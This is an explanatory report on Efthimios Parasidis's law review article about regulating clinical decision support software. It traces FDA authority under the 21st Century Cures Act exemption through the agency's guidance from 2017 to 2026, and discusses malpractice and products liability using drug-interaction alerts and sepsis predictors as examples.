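# Efthimios Parasidis's "Clinical Decision Support: Elements of a Sensible Legal Framework"

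## What is the article, and what law does it examine?

"Clinical Decision Support: Elements of a Sensible Legal Framework" is a 2018 law review article by Efthimios Parasidis, a professor of law and public health at Ohio State University. It is about clinical decision support (CDS) software, which combines data about a patient with medical knowledge to give clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations. In the United States, only some of these programs legally count as medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees drugs and medical devices, has authority over only those programs. In December 2016, Congress changed which programs count as devices through the 21st Century Cures Act.

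The article appears on pages 183 to 228 of volume 20 of the *Journal of Health Care Law & Policy*, which the University of Maryland's law school founded in 1997 for readers in law, medicine and health policy. Parasidis's curriculum vitae (2024) places it in issue 1, while the publication list on the Moritz College of Law's page *Efthimios Parasidis, B.A., MBE, J.D.* gives the volume, year and first page but no issue number. The journal's *About This Journal* page describes its contents as "solution-based articles." The title of Parasidis's article fits that description, since it concerns what the law should contain as well as what it does contain.

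Parasidis earned a law degree and a master's degree in bioethics from the University of Pennsylvania in 2000, in the first class of a joint program between the law school and the Center for Bioethics. At Ohio State, Parasidis has taught FDA law and policy as well as torts, the law of civil injuries. Parasidis also wrote a 2011 *Wisconsin Law Review* article on what its title calls "legislative failure" in the regulation of medical products, and a 2015 book chapter on how the FDA monitors products once they are on the market. Parasidis has been interested in CDS software since at least March 2010, when he lectured to medical informatics students at Northwestern University on its legal and ethical issues. In February 2017, eight weeks after the Cures Act became law, Parasidis gave a lecture in Columbus titled "From Snake Oil to the 21st Century Cures Act," and in April 2017 took part in a roundtable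 on medical automation and robotics policy at the University of Maryland.

### Two kinds of decision support

The oldest and most familiar kind of CDS software is the drug-interaction alert. When a physician orders a drug on a computer, the software checks it and the patient's other medications against a table of combinations known to be dangerous. If it finds a match, it displays a warning, usually with a note on what the interaction does and how serious it is. The physician then cancels the order, changes it or overrides the warning. People wrote every entry in the table, generally from published studies, so a physician who doubts a warning can trace it to its source.

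Such software can still work badly. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, observed that many systems warned far too often, and that physicians could develop "alert fatigue" and lose much of the benefit. They added that excessive warnings might even increase a physician's exposure to malpractice claims (claims that a clinician gave care below the professional standard). A physician who has learned to click past trivial warnings may eventually click past a serious one.

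A sepsis predictor instead estimates a patient's probability of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's response damages its own organs. Treatment works best early, when the signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. To build a predictor by machine learning, a developer gathers the records of many past patients, marks which of them developed sepsis, and has a computer find the combination of measurements that best separates the two groups. A simple model multiplies each measurement, such as heart rate, temperature or white cell count, by a weight, adds the products, and converts the total into a probability. A hospital then runs the model on its current patients, recalculates the score as new readings arrive, and alerts a nurse or physician when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more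 false alarms.

The weights that produce a given score are learned from data, not written by a person. In more complex models there may be millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a reason a physician would recognize. The score's accuracy depends on how closely the hospital's patients and record-keeping resemble those in the original data. A table of drug interactions works fairly well across hospitals, but a statistical model may not, so validation (testing whether software performs as claimed on the patients and in the setting where clinicians use it) matters much more for statistical models.

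### What makes a product a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute behind the FDA's powers, defines a medical device broadly. The definition covers an instrument, apparatus, machine, "contrivance" or similar article, including a component or accessory, that meets one of several tests. The most important test for software is whether the maker intends the product for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. A second test covers products meant to affect the body's structure or function. The definition excludes products that achieve their main purpose through chemical action or metabolism, most of which are drugs.

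Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which regulators judge largely from its labels, advertising, sales statements and design. A general-purpose spreadsheet is not a device even if a physician calculates doses with it, but software that does the same arithmetic could well be one if it is sold as a tool for calculating chemotherapy doses.

If a product counts as a device, the FDA's requirements depend on its risk, which the statute divides into three classes. Makers of class I devices, which pose the least risk, mostly have to register with the agency, list their products, label them properly, follow rules on manufacturing quality and report serious injuries. Makers of class II devices have the same duties and usually must also meet requirements specific to the type of device, such as particular tests. Class III covers devices that sustain life or pose a potentially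 unreasonable risk of illness or injury, when the controls for classes I and II would not give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness.

A device's class determines its route to market. Bexis (2018), on the *Drug & Device Law* blog, described two routes for AI that makes recommendations to physicians. Its maker could show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, or else obtain premarket approval, a demanding review in which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness, generally with clinical data. Bexis thought the easier route, substantial equivalence, might be closed because AI is so unlike earlier devices. That account omits a third route, De Novo classification, through which the FDA can place a new kind of device with low or moderate risk directly in class I or II. The agency had already used De Novo for AI products earlier in 2018, including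 a Viz.ai program that examines brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. Device status therefore burdens software developers, but it does not always require premarket approval.

### The FDA's approach before 2016

For most of the computer era, the FDA claimed wide authority over medical software but used only part of it. The clearest cases involved software inside a physical product, where a fault in the code is a fault in the device. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, gave the examples of pacemakers, drug infusion pumps and diagnostic test kits. Stand-alone programs were less clear-cut, and Evans and Ossorio recounted that in 2013 the FDA and its counterparts in other countries settled on a definition of "software as a medical device," which covers programs that serve a medical purpose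 without being part of any medical hardware.

Since the 1980s, the FDA had been trying to decide which stand-alone programs to regulate. In a 1989 draft policy, it proposed not to regulate software that allowed for "competent human intervention" before a patient was affected, reasoning that a physician who could check the output would protect the patient, making regulation unnecessary. The FDA withdrew the draft in 2005, by which time medical software had become far more varied and complex, and did not replace it with a comprehensive policy. In 2013 it issued guidance on mobile medical apps, a nonbinding document explaining how it reads the law, and concentrated on the riskier apps. Apps that analyzed an individual patient's data to produce a diagnosis or a treatment plan, such as software for planning radiation therapy, stayed under active oversight. For many simpler apps the agency announced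 "enforcement discretion," meaning that it might have authority over them but did not plan to use it.

A 2014 report by the FDA and two other federal agencies came closest to a general policy on CDS software. It put most decision support into a category called health management, which included drug-interaction alerts, reminders about preventive care and suggestions of possible diagnoses based on a patient's record. The FDA did not intend to focus its oversight on these products, even when they met the definition of a device. Software that detected disease in images or analyzed electrocardiograms went into a separate category that the FDA would continue to regulate.

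This arrangement worked for developers, but it was fragile because enforcement discretion reflects an agency's priorities, and a later administration can withdraw it without any change in the law. A developer whose product met the definition of a device was still legally the maker of an uncleared device. Hospitals were uncertain too. According to *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, today's ambiguity comes from this history, and health systems know that some of the CDS software they use falls under FDA oversight, but light enforcement keeps existing practice in place.

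### The Cures Act exemption

President Obama signed the Cures Act on December 13, 2016. One of its provisions removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. Four of them cover administrative work such as billing, general wellness, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of test results and other device data. The fifth, at 21 U.S.C. § 360j(o)(1)(E), is the one for decision support. A function has to meet four conditions to qualify:

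1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system."
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give that professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
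4. Its purpose is also to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software in deciding about an individual patient.

Software must meet every condition to qualify for the exemption, and the first excludes much of what people ordinarily call decision support. The FDA described Viz.ai's stroke program as clinical decision support software when it allowed it onto the market, but the program cannot qualify because it reads brain scans, however well its output is explained. The third condition excludes software that advises patients or their families directly.

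The fourth condition, independent review, is the most important. It writes into statute the idea behind the 1989 draft, that a clinician who can check the computer can take the place of the regulator. Under the 1989 draft, it was enough for a competent person to stand between the computer and the patient, but the Cures Act also requires that this person have access to the reasons for the software's recommendations. Evans and Ossorio devoted a section of their article to whether CDS software can explain its recommendations in terms a doctor can understand, a reasonable question when a model has a very large number of weights.

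Like the definition of a device, the condition depends on the maker's intention. The maker must have designed and presented the product so that a clinician could examine the basis for its advice and reach a separate judgment. Software does not become a device just because a resident accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation. Short summaries tend to omit the role of intention. Al-Faruque (2022), in *Legal expert*, reported that the Act exempts software that is not the clinician's "primary decision resource" and that lets physicians review the basis for a decision. This describes the fourth condition well but leaves out intention and the bar on images and signals.

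A drug-interaction alert passes fairly easily because it works from a list of medications, is meant for a physician, and can show both the interaction and the study behind it. The sepsis predictor is a closer case. A stream of readings from a bedside monitor might be a "pattern or signal," and a bare risk score gives a nurse little to review. Listing the readings that raised the score would help, but how much explanation is enough has remained in dispute. The FDA issued final guidance on the question in September 2022 and new versions on January 6 and January 29, 2026.

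Developers make the first judgment about whether a product qualifies, and the Act does not require them to ask the FDA. A developer who concludes that a product does qualify can sell it without federal device review, without registering as a device maker and without having to report injuries to the FDA. Whether a product qualifies may also matter in court. Evans and Pasquale pointed out in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that software regulated by the FDA seems to have the status of a medical product, which bears on whether an injured patient can sue its maker under product liability law.

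### How the FDA can regain authority

Congress allows the FDA to bring exempted decision support back under regulation. The agency must first find that use of a particular software function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences." It must then publish a proposed order in the *Federal Register*, the government's official daily journal, with its reasoning and evidence, and allow at least 30 days for public comment. The function counts as a device again only after the FDA issues a final order. The same procedure applies to the exemptions for patient records and for the storage and display of device data, but not to those for administrative and wellness software.

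In making this finding, the FDA has to weigh four factors: how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed to perform as intended, how far the software is meant to support a clinician's judgment, whether the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its advice, and who will use it and where. The second and third overlap heavily with the conditions for the exemption itself. A program that truly meets those conditions will tend to do well on both factors, so a case for taking back authority would probably rest on the severity of the harm or on the setting, such as an emergency department where a clinician has no time to read the explanation on the screen.

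The procedure is a poor tool for catching problems early because it is slow, works function by function, and requires evidence of danger about products whose makers do not have to report injuries to the agency. The FDA has other options, however. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017), a law firm's note to clients three weeks after the signing, identified "several avenues" by which the FDA could still apply device requirements to exempted functions, and warned that many decision support functions remained open to regulation. One avenue concerns products that mix exempt and regulated functions. The FDA may not regulate the exempt part, but when it reviews the regulated part, it may assess how the exempt part affects it. Another is a clause preserving the agency's authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class. That clause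 requires no proposed order or comment period, and Congress did not explain how it fits with an exemption whose conditions do not include risk.

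## How does Parasidis analyse the FDA's authority over this software?

Parasidis's curriculum vitae and the journal's contents page do not show how Parasidis views the FDA's authority, the exemption's faults or ways to repair them. The curriculum vitae gives the article's citation but no abstract. It places the article in Volume 20, Issue 1 (2017), but the contents page for that issue lists only two articles, neither by Parasidis. The article begins on page 183, so it probably belongs to issue 2. These records also do not show whether the article discusses the draft guidance that the FDA published in December 2017, although a 2018 publication date makes that possible.

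Anyone analyzing the FDA's authority over CDS software in 2018 had to decide what independent review requires and whether software built by machine learning could ever allow it. Barbara Evans and Pilar Ossorio addressed both questions that year.

### Can software explain itself to a doctor?

Evans and Ossorio began with the physician's role in using CDS software. They asked whether software can explain its recommendations to a doctor, whether the Cures Act had set a workable standard, and what the FDA would have to do for the Act to work. The Act does not define how good the reasons behind a recommendation must be. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) quoted the view that "the crux of effective implementation" was for the FDA to state the transparency standards that CDS software must meet.

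A sepsis predictor shows why such standards are hard to write. Suppose it puts a patient's risk at 40 percent and shows that a fast heart rate contributed most to the score. A nurse who knows that the patient is in pain after surgery can discount that reading, because pain also raises the heart rate. The nurse has then reviewed part of the basis for the alert, but cannot tell whether the model gives heart rate the right weight, because that weight came from thousands of past records that nobody at the bedside can inspect.

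Doctors often rely on things they cannot fully explain, including many laboratory tests, but regulators or laboratories have usually checked those tests beforehand. Exempt CDS software does not have to pass an FDA check before doctors use it.

Evans later gave a constitutional reason for limiting the FDA's role. According to *Article on FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech*, a summary by CLEAR (an association for professional licensing bodies), Evans argued that physicians have rights over which sources of evidence to consider when advising a patient. Evans read the Cures Act as limiting the FDA's jurisdiction and requiring procedures that prevent unjustified intrusions on physicians' free speech. The argument suits the drug-interaction alert, which works much like a reference book, better than the sepsis predictor, which produces a new measurement of the patient.

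### The two examples under the exemption

The bar on images and signals does not affect the drug-interaction alert. Whether the sepsis predictor passes depends on its inputs. A model that uses the patient's age, diagnoses and one white cell count arguably passes. A model that takes in heart rate and blood pressure every few minutes from a bedside monitor looks much more like software that analyzes a "pattern or signal," and most sepsis predictors need frequent readings because the illness develops over hours.

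Both programs arguably analyze medical information about a patient. The alert also draws on general medical information, such as drug labels and published studies. The vital signs that a sepsis model analyzes are medical information in the ordinary sense, so on that reading the medical-information condition adds little to the bar on signals.

Based on the statute's text alone, a sepsis alert sent to a nurse and a drug warning sent to a physician both seem to qualify as support for a health care professional. The statute does not require the software to offer several options, and it does not mention risk scores or urgent decisions.

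Independent review separates the two examples more sharply. The drug-interaction alert passes if it shows the interaction and its source, but fails if it blocks an order with a red warning that doesn't name the interaction, because the physician then has nothing to review. The sepsis predictor is harder to review because its score depends on learned weights, and the patient may be deteriorating while the physician tries to understand it. A properly designed alert therefore falls outside the FDA's authority. The predictor probably falls inside it, most clearly because it uses repeated readings, but a developer could dispute this in 2018, and the statute alone did not settle it.

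### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

The FDA published its first interpretation of the exemption, a draft guidance, on December 7, 2017, a year after the Act. McDermott's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance on CDS Software and Revises Medical Software Policies* (2017) described the draft as "highly anticipated" and noted that the agency also proposed revising four existing guidance documents to fit the new law.

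The draft's demanding test for independent review required that a clinician be able to reach the same recommendation from accessible, understandable and publicly available sources, without relying primarily on the software. Drug-interaction alerts could meet this test, and MedCity News reported that alerts based on FDA-approved drug labels would not need the agency's clearance. A sepsis model trained on a company's private collection of patient records could hardly meet it, because no clinician can work out the model's score from published literature.

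Industry groups objected to the breadth of the test. In comments that RAPS reported, AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, wanted transparency to concern the information underlying a recommendation "rather than the algorithm itself." Health IT Now, a coalition that promotes health software, also held that Congress had meant the data to be transparent, not the algorithms. This interpretation would make the test much easier to meet, since the developer of the sepsis predictor would only have to show the temperature, heart rate and other readings behind a score. It would also weaken the safeguard, because the nurse can usually see those readings in the patient's record already, and they do not reveal why the score is 40 percent.

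The other main complaint was about trivial software. An opinion piece in Health Data Management, *FDA extends regulatory reach to low-risk CDS software*, argued that the draft left transparency as the only reliable way to avoid regulation, even for kinds of programs sold for decades. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, warned that fewer products might reach the market. Speaking for himself, its general counsel, Bradley Merrill Thompson, told MedCity News that some of the proposals were disappointing after a wait of several years.

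The FDA's second draft, in September 2019, took risk into account. It sorted software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the decision, using a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The FDA proposed to leave alone some software for professionals that informed the care of non-serious conditions, even if the professional could not review its reasoning. This concession did not cover the sepsis predictor, because sepsis is life-threatening. The drug-interaction alert did not need the concession as long as it showed its sources.

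In *NCHR Comments FDA's Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), the National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from the makers of the products it studies, welcomed the effort to clarify the rules. But it warned that CDS software could harm patients and asked the FDA to be clearer about the information it required. The Federation of American Hospitals raised a procedural objection in *FAH Comments on FDA CDS Draft Guidance* (2020). It argued that the draft expanded on the criteria Congress had written, and that an agency wishing to do this should make binding rules through public notice and comment, as a recent presidential order had directed.

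Companies had complained that the FDA's 2017 draft lacked a risk framework, and other commenters later told the agency that its risk framework violated the Cures Act. These complaints are compatible because the FDA can use risk to decide which devices to leave alone, but not to decide which software qualifies for the exemption, since Congress did not make low risk a condition.

### The stricter reading of 2022

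In its final guidance of September 2022, the FDA largely abandoned the risk framework. *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023), by the law firm Cooley, found that the guidance mentioned the framework only in passing but kept several of its principles. The FDA also dropped its policy of leaving alone certain software for patients and caregivers, which another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2022), considered a significant change. Cooley thought some of the changes were more of form than substance, because the FDA referred developers of patient software to its other policies on low-risk devices.

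The most important change for the two examples was in what counts as supporting a professional. The FDA now held that software did not qualify if it gave a specific diagnosis, treatment or preventive measure instead of a set of options. It also excluded software that produced a risk score for a specific disease or was meant for time-critical decisions. Its examples of regulated devices included software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional. The consultancy Innolitics provides a transcript of the full text, *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*.

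A sepsis predictor therefore failed to qualify for the exemption on several grounds. It gave a risk score, it concerned an urgent decision, and if it used repeated measurements, the FDA treated them as a pattern. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not have made it exempt. Drug-interaction notifications remained exempt if developers worded them carefully. A notification could warn that two drugs interact and list several alternatives, but telling the physician to prescribe one particular replacement risked making the software a device.

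In its 2022 guidance, the FDA explained independent review to developers more fully. It recommended that they describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing, and tell the user when a patient's data were missing or unusual. These recommendations partly met the need for transparency standards raised by Evans and Ossorio's question. A nurse who learns that a sepsis model performed poorly on patients recovering from surgery has a better reason to doubt an alert than one who sees only the patient's readings.

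### Did the FDA exceed the statute?

Thompson told Al-Faruque that the FDA was trying to block what Congress had done and was "reaching nonsensical conclusions about what statutory language means." Thompson believed the agency had realized it could not defend its risk framework and had found another way to narrow the exemption. Senator Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate's health committee, also objected. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Cassidy and other critics complained that the FDA had held back new products by imposing conditions that were unnecessary and arguably had no basis in the statute.

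The objection is strong against the rule on single recommendations. Congress wrote of "supporting or providing recommendations," and a physician can review one recommendation just as well as five. Often there is only one sensible answer, such as stopping a drug to which the patient is severely allergic, and requiring the software to list others would make the software worse.

The argument is weaker against the rule on urgent decisions. Software does not really enable professionals to review its reasoning if they have no time to read it. The FDA may have attached this point to the wrong condition, since it concerns independent review more than support, but it has a basis in the statutory text. A successful challenge to the rules on single recommendations and risk scores would not have freed most sepsis predictors from FDA regulation, because the statute itself contains the bar on patterns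 and signals.

The FDA held its position for more than three years. According to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, critics filed two petitions asking the agency to withdraw its guidance, and the FDA reaffirmed its reading in questions and answers dated December 20, 2024. Two months later, Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, reported that Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when it issued the 2017 draft, now thought the agency's approach to some AI tools inside electronic records "could be at odds with the original intent" of the law.

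Others thought the exemption already went too far. An opinion article in Scientific American urged Congress to end it for CDS systems widely used in American hospitals. The article accepted that developers do not intend these systems to decide care alone, but argued that health workers often rely on them heavily anyway, so the software affects what happens to patients. This argument directly challenges the exemption's reliance on the developer's intention.

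In a commentary for The Hospitalist, *FDA Regulation of Predictive Clinical Decision-Support Tools*, Gary Weissman compared medical software to the cockpit alerts that overwhelmed pilots before two plane crashes that killed 346 people. Pilots, like physicians, are highly trained and nominally in control, but training does not guarantee that they will sort out many simultaneous warnings correctly. The analogy supports testing how clinicians respond to alerts in practice. It does not show that FDA review is the best way to do this, particularly for a familiar drug-interaction table, where the main fault may be that a hospital switched on too many warnings.

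### The looser rewrite of 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency had not sought public comment, which they considered unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the document does not mention AI.

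The guidance's main concession is for software that gives one specific recommendation. The FDA still considers this software a device, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. Gonzalez and Newberger found this part of the guidance "a bit confusing." The FDA had removed its earlier statement that a single output made software a device, yet it kept the rule against specific outputs and said it did not intend to enforce that rule in some cases.

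The change is useful for the drug-interaction alert. If a patient's other medications rule out every replacement but one, the software can now name that drug with little risk of enforcement. CITI Program, which provides research and compliance training, says drug-interaction alerts typically meet the condition that software support a professional.

The sepsis predictor gains much less. The FDA clarified that a single test result can be medical information, but continuous or repeated measurements still count as a pattern or signal, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Software for time-critical decisions is also still typically a device, according to the Digital Medicine Society, because its user lacks the time to verify the recommendation. The promise not to enforce covers only software that meets the other conditions, so it does not cover a predictor that tracks a bedside monitor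 and alerts a nurse within minutes. A tool that estimates a longer-term risk from one set of laboratory results would be more likely to qualify.

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Haynes Boone's title, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), implied a large shift, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. "Incremental" better describes these two examples, which stay on the same sides of the line as in 2022.

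The rewrite only partly answers Thompson and Cassidy. Developers get relief from the rule on single recommendations, but only through enforcement discretion, the same fragile arrangement they had before 2016. The FDA did not concede that Congress had exempted such software. On Evans and Ossorio's question, the agency now encourages developers to run usability tests of whether professionals can understand the basis of a recommendation. These tests are sensible because they put the explanation in front of doctors, but they are voluntary.

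## What does the article propose on transparency, validation and liability?

Parasidis's article supports applying products liability law to CDS software, so that makers and sellers would answer for injuries that defective software causes. Evans and Pasquale cite the article for this position and connect that position with automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. They say this bias can arise when overworked professionals look for tools to ease their workload, and that courts need to recognize and counteract it.

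They cite Parasidis only on liability and attribute no rule to him on what developers must disclose or how they must test their software. Other lawyers and an industry group made proposals on those subjects. Liability affects both, because a developer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to explain its product better and test it more.

Automation bias is a problem for the Cures Act exemption, which relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. There is good reason to hold the developer partly liable for those mistakes, because the developer can fix the software for every hospital at once, while suing a physician who missed a mistake doesn't fix it.

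### Liability under existing law

A patient harmed by a physician's error would normally sue for malpractice. According to Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), the patient must prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it through a negligent act, and that this negligence caused the patient harm. In most states, the standard of care is what an average physician in the country would have done in the same situation, and expert witnesses tell the jury what that is. Patients who sue win only about one case in five, according to figures from California jury verdicts.

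Using CDS software does little to change a physician's liability. Courts assume that physicians exercise their own judgment whatever aids they use, so a physician who follows bad advice without questioning it would probably be liable even if the mistake was in the software's database. Ridgely and Greenberg concluded that reliance on CDS software would not be a defense. Ignoring the software is also risky, because it records every warning a physician overrides, and a patient's lawyer can show that record to a jury.

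These rules may also discourage physicians from using software where it would help most. In a *JAMA* viewpoint covered by MedTech Dive, law academics from the University of Michigan and Harvard argued that physicians have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they have already decided. The standard of care protects physicians when they do what other physicians do, even if the software's unusual suggestion is better. The academics said this might change and reliance on software could one day be a defense.

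Hospitals can be liable in two ways. First, a hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees. It is generally not liable for independent contractors, which many physicians are, although some courts have held hospitals responsible for contractors who had to follow detailed workplace rules. Second, a hospital can be liable for its own negligence, because it has duties to keep equipment safe, choose competent physicians, supervise care and enforce adequate policies. To win this second kind of claim, the patient has to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the flaw that caused the injury.

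Products liability covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. In its strict form, it can make even a careful company pay. Ridgely and Greenberg found in 2012 that no court had yet applied it to computer software, and Bexis still regarded this as an obstacle in 2018. One reason is that courts have often seen software as information or a service. Another is that a physician decides what to do with a drug-interaction alert, whereas software inside a pacemaker acts on the patient with little chance for anyone to intervene.

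Developers may have a further defense in the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by warning the physician rather than the patient. A federal appeals court reasoned in 1974 that the physician knows both the drug and the patient, and can weigh the benefits against the dangers. Ridgely and Greenberg thought it reasonable to assume that CDS developers would have similar protection. The analogy works when the software warns the physician, but it works poorly when the software fails to give a warning it should have given, because the physician then has nothing to weigh.

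### How FDA regulation could make software a "product"

Evans and Pasquale offered a way around the courts' reluctance. The FDA regulates products such as drugs and devices, while the states license and supervise medical services. So when the FDA regulates a program as a device, it has decided that the program is a product. A state court that disagreed would in effect be ruling that the FDA had exceeded its authority, which is a matter for federal courts. Judges also tend to defer to the agency's technical classifications. Evans and Pasquale concluded that state courts would probably accept the FDA's view and allow products liability claims.

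Federal law sometimes blocks state lawsuits over devices that the FDA has reviewed. Evans and Pasquale thought the agency's planned approach to software would generally still allow such suits, except possibly for class III devices.

The argument is persuasive for regulated software, but it does not directly help patients injured by exempt software. Evans and Pasquale saw that a developer can exploit this gap by labeling its program as unsuitable for use without a professional's independent review, avoiding FDA regulation, and then arguing in court that it provides a service. If a physician relies mainly on the program anyway, the developer can say that the physician misused it.

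Automation bias is a reason for products liability whether or not the FDA regulates the software. A physician is as likely to trust an exempt program too much as a regulated one, and perhaps more likely, since hospitals use exempt programs such as drug-interaction alerts every day. Courts that accepted this reason would still have to decide that exempt software is a product, but they would have a policy argument for doing so.

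### An invented case: the missing interaction

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a physician prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously increase warfarin's effect. The hospital's software should warn about this well-known interaction, but the developer accidentally deleted the entry during an update, so it shows "no interactions found." The physician signs the order, and a week later the patient has a brain bleed.

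The malpractice claim against the physician is fairly strong. An expert would testify that a prudent physician knows about this interaction or looks it up, and the software's failure to flag it would not excuse the mistake. With an obscure interaction, the physician would have a better defense, because an average physician might also have missed it. Ridgely and Greenberg pointed out that a physician who misses an interaction while using the software would presumably have missed it without the software too. The software would add to the physician's liability only if it had changed the standard of care or recorded evidence that would not otherwise exist.

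If the physician is an employee, the hospital is also liable for the physician's negligence. A separate claim against the hospital over the software depends on what the hospital knew. The patient would have a good case if a pharmacist had reported the missing entry a month earlier and nobody had acted. The claim would be much weaker if nobody had noticed the problem, unless a reasonable hospital would have checked the update before installing it.

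The developer is the hardest party to hold liable, even though it made the original mistake. Under ordinary negligence law, the patient would need to show very poor programming, a failure to test the update or some other departure from normal industry practice, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. If the hospital's technicians had changed the software even slightly, the developer could blame them.

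The hospital may know more about the fault than the patient does, but its contract often prevents it from recovering the cost from the developer. Ridgely and Greenberg found that most medical software vendors disclaim warranties and insist on clauses that protect them from liability even when users follow instructions exactly. Evans and Pasquale added that contracts for electronic records may include gag clauses, which stop hospitals from disclosing safety problems. The physician and the hospital could therefore end up paying for the developer's error.

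Under products liability, which Parasidis's article favors, the patient could sue the developer without proving carelessness. The accidental deletion looks like a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended the table to include the combination but delivered a version without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines such a defect as a departure from a product's intended design "even though all possible care was exercised." The contract with the hospital would not defeat the claim, because two companies cannot sign away a patient's right to sue.

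The result would be less certain if the developer had deliberately left the combination out to reduce alerts. That would be a design decision, and the patient would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The patient would still have a good argument, because adding one line to a table takes little work and the danger is well known. The patient could also claim that the developer failed to warn users that the table was incomplete, and the developer might respond that it had warned the hospital's physicians in the manual. The learned intermediary doctrine would help the developer against that claim, but not against the claim about the deleted entry.

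The missing entry is also easy to prove, since anyone with access to the table can see it is absent. A fault in a sepsis predictor would be much harder to prove. Bexis expected patients in such cases to use a "malfunction theory," which lets them infer a defect from the product's failure without identifying the defect. But most states allow that theory only in strict liability claims, so the patient would first have to persuade the court that software is a product.

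The physician would remain liable in every version of the case, because malpractice and products liability claims can arise from the same injury. Products liability would add a defendant who could share the cost, which partly answers the complaint that physicians are blamed for software they cannot inspect. But a physician who should have recognized a well-known danger would still have to explain the mistake.

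### Alert fatigue and the safe harbor

The strongest practical objection to holding developers liable for missing warnings is that they will add too many. Ridgely and Greenberg reported that this was already happening. Lawyers had advised vendors that leaving out a drug interaction could lead to a claim, so vendors included almost every interaction and used contracts to stop hospitals from changing the severity of the warnings. In one study Ridgely and Greenberg cited, 11 percent of prescribing orders triggered an alert, and clinicians went ahead with 88 percent of those orders. In another, clinicians found only one alert in nine helpful.

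Vendors could in theory also face products liability for excessive warnings. Ridgely and Greenberg suggested that a patient might call a program defective because it gave so many alerts that they became useless, and they were unsure whether excessive or missing warnings exposed vendors to more risk. Developers would probably still worry more about omissions, because a jury can easily understand how one missing warning injured a patient, while the harm from thousands of trivial alerts is spread out and hard to trace.

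One possible remedy is a safe harbor, a statute protecting people from liability if they follow an approved standard. The federal government had asked the RAND Corporation, where Ridgely and Greenberg worked, and Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts hospital group, to produce an agreed list of clinically significant drug interactions. If using the list gave vendors legal protection, they could remove trivial warnings without worrying about being held liable for leaving one out. Physicians would see fewer alerts and might take the remaining ones more seriously.

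Ridgely and Greenberg considered the idea worth examining, along with other ways to protect physicians and vendors, but their first instinct was that no "legal magic bullet" existed. They doubted that physicians would need special protection if hospitals used good software, or that such protection would help if the software was bad. A widely accepted list might also become part of the standard of care without a new statute, which would give physicians whose software followed the list a reasonable defense.

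A narrow safe harbor is compatible with products liability. The warfarin combination would be on any sensible list, so a developer who deleted it would lose the protection, and an injured patient could still sue. A patient injured by a rare, unlisted interaction might have no claim against the developer. Lawmakers would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of fewer useless alerts for everyone else, and knowing how many injuries the shorter list prevented would help.

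### What developers would disclose

In 2017, the software industry's Clinical Decision Support Coalition published voluntary transparency guidelines for medium-risk software that the FDA would not regulate. In *Why New Guidelines Are the Best Way to Address Medium-Risk CDS Software* (HealthTech Magazine, 2017), Thompson acknowledged that software could harm patients if defective but argued that the FDA should not regulate all of it. Thompson wanted regulators to use premarket review sparingly because it raises costs and, more importantly, delays new technology.

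For the coalition, transparency meant giving users access to the clinical logic the software applies and the patient data behind a recommendation, so that they could check whether the recommendation was accurate. The coalition asked for more than the trade groups that wanted to disclose the underlying information but not the algorithm. The guidelines were voluntary, but Thompson thought the Cures Act gave developers a reason to follow them, since transparent software could stay outside the FDA's authority.

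The coalition also described that authority more narrowly than the statute does. According to MobiHealthNews' *CDS Coalition drops voluntary guidelines for unregulated clinical decision support software*, the FDA would regulate high-risk software, which the coalition defined as software that the user has no reasonable opportunity to review and that could seriously hurt someone if it failed. None of the statutory exemption's conditions concerns harm.

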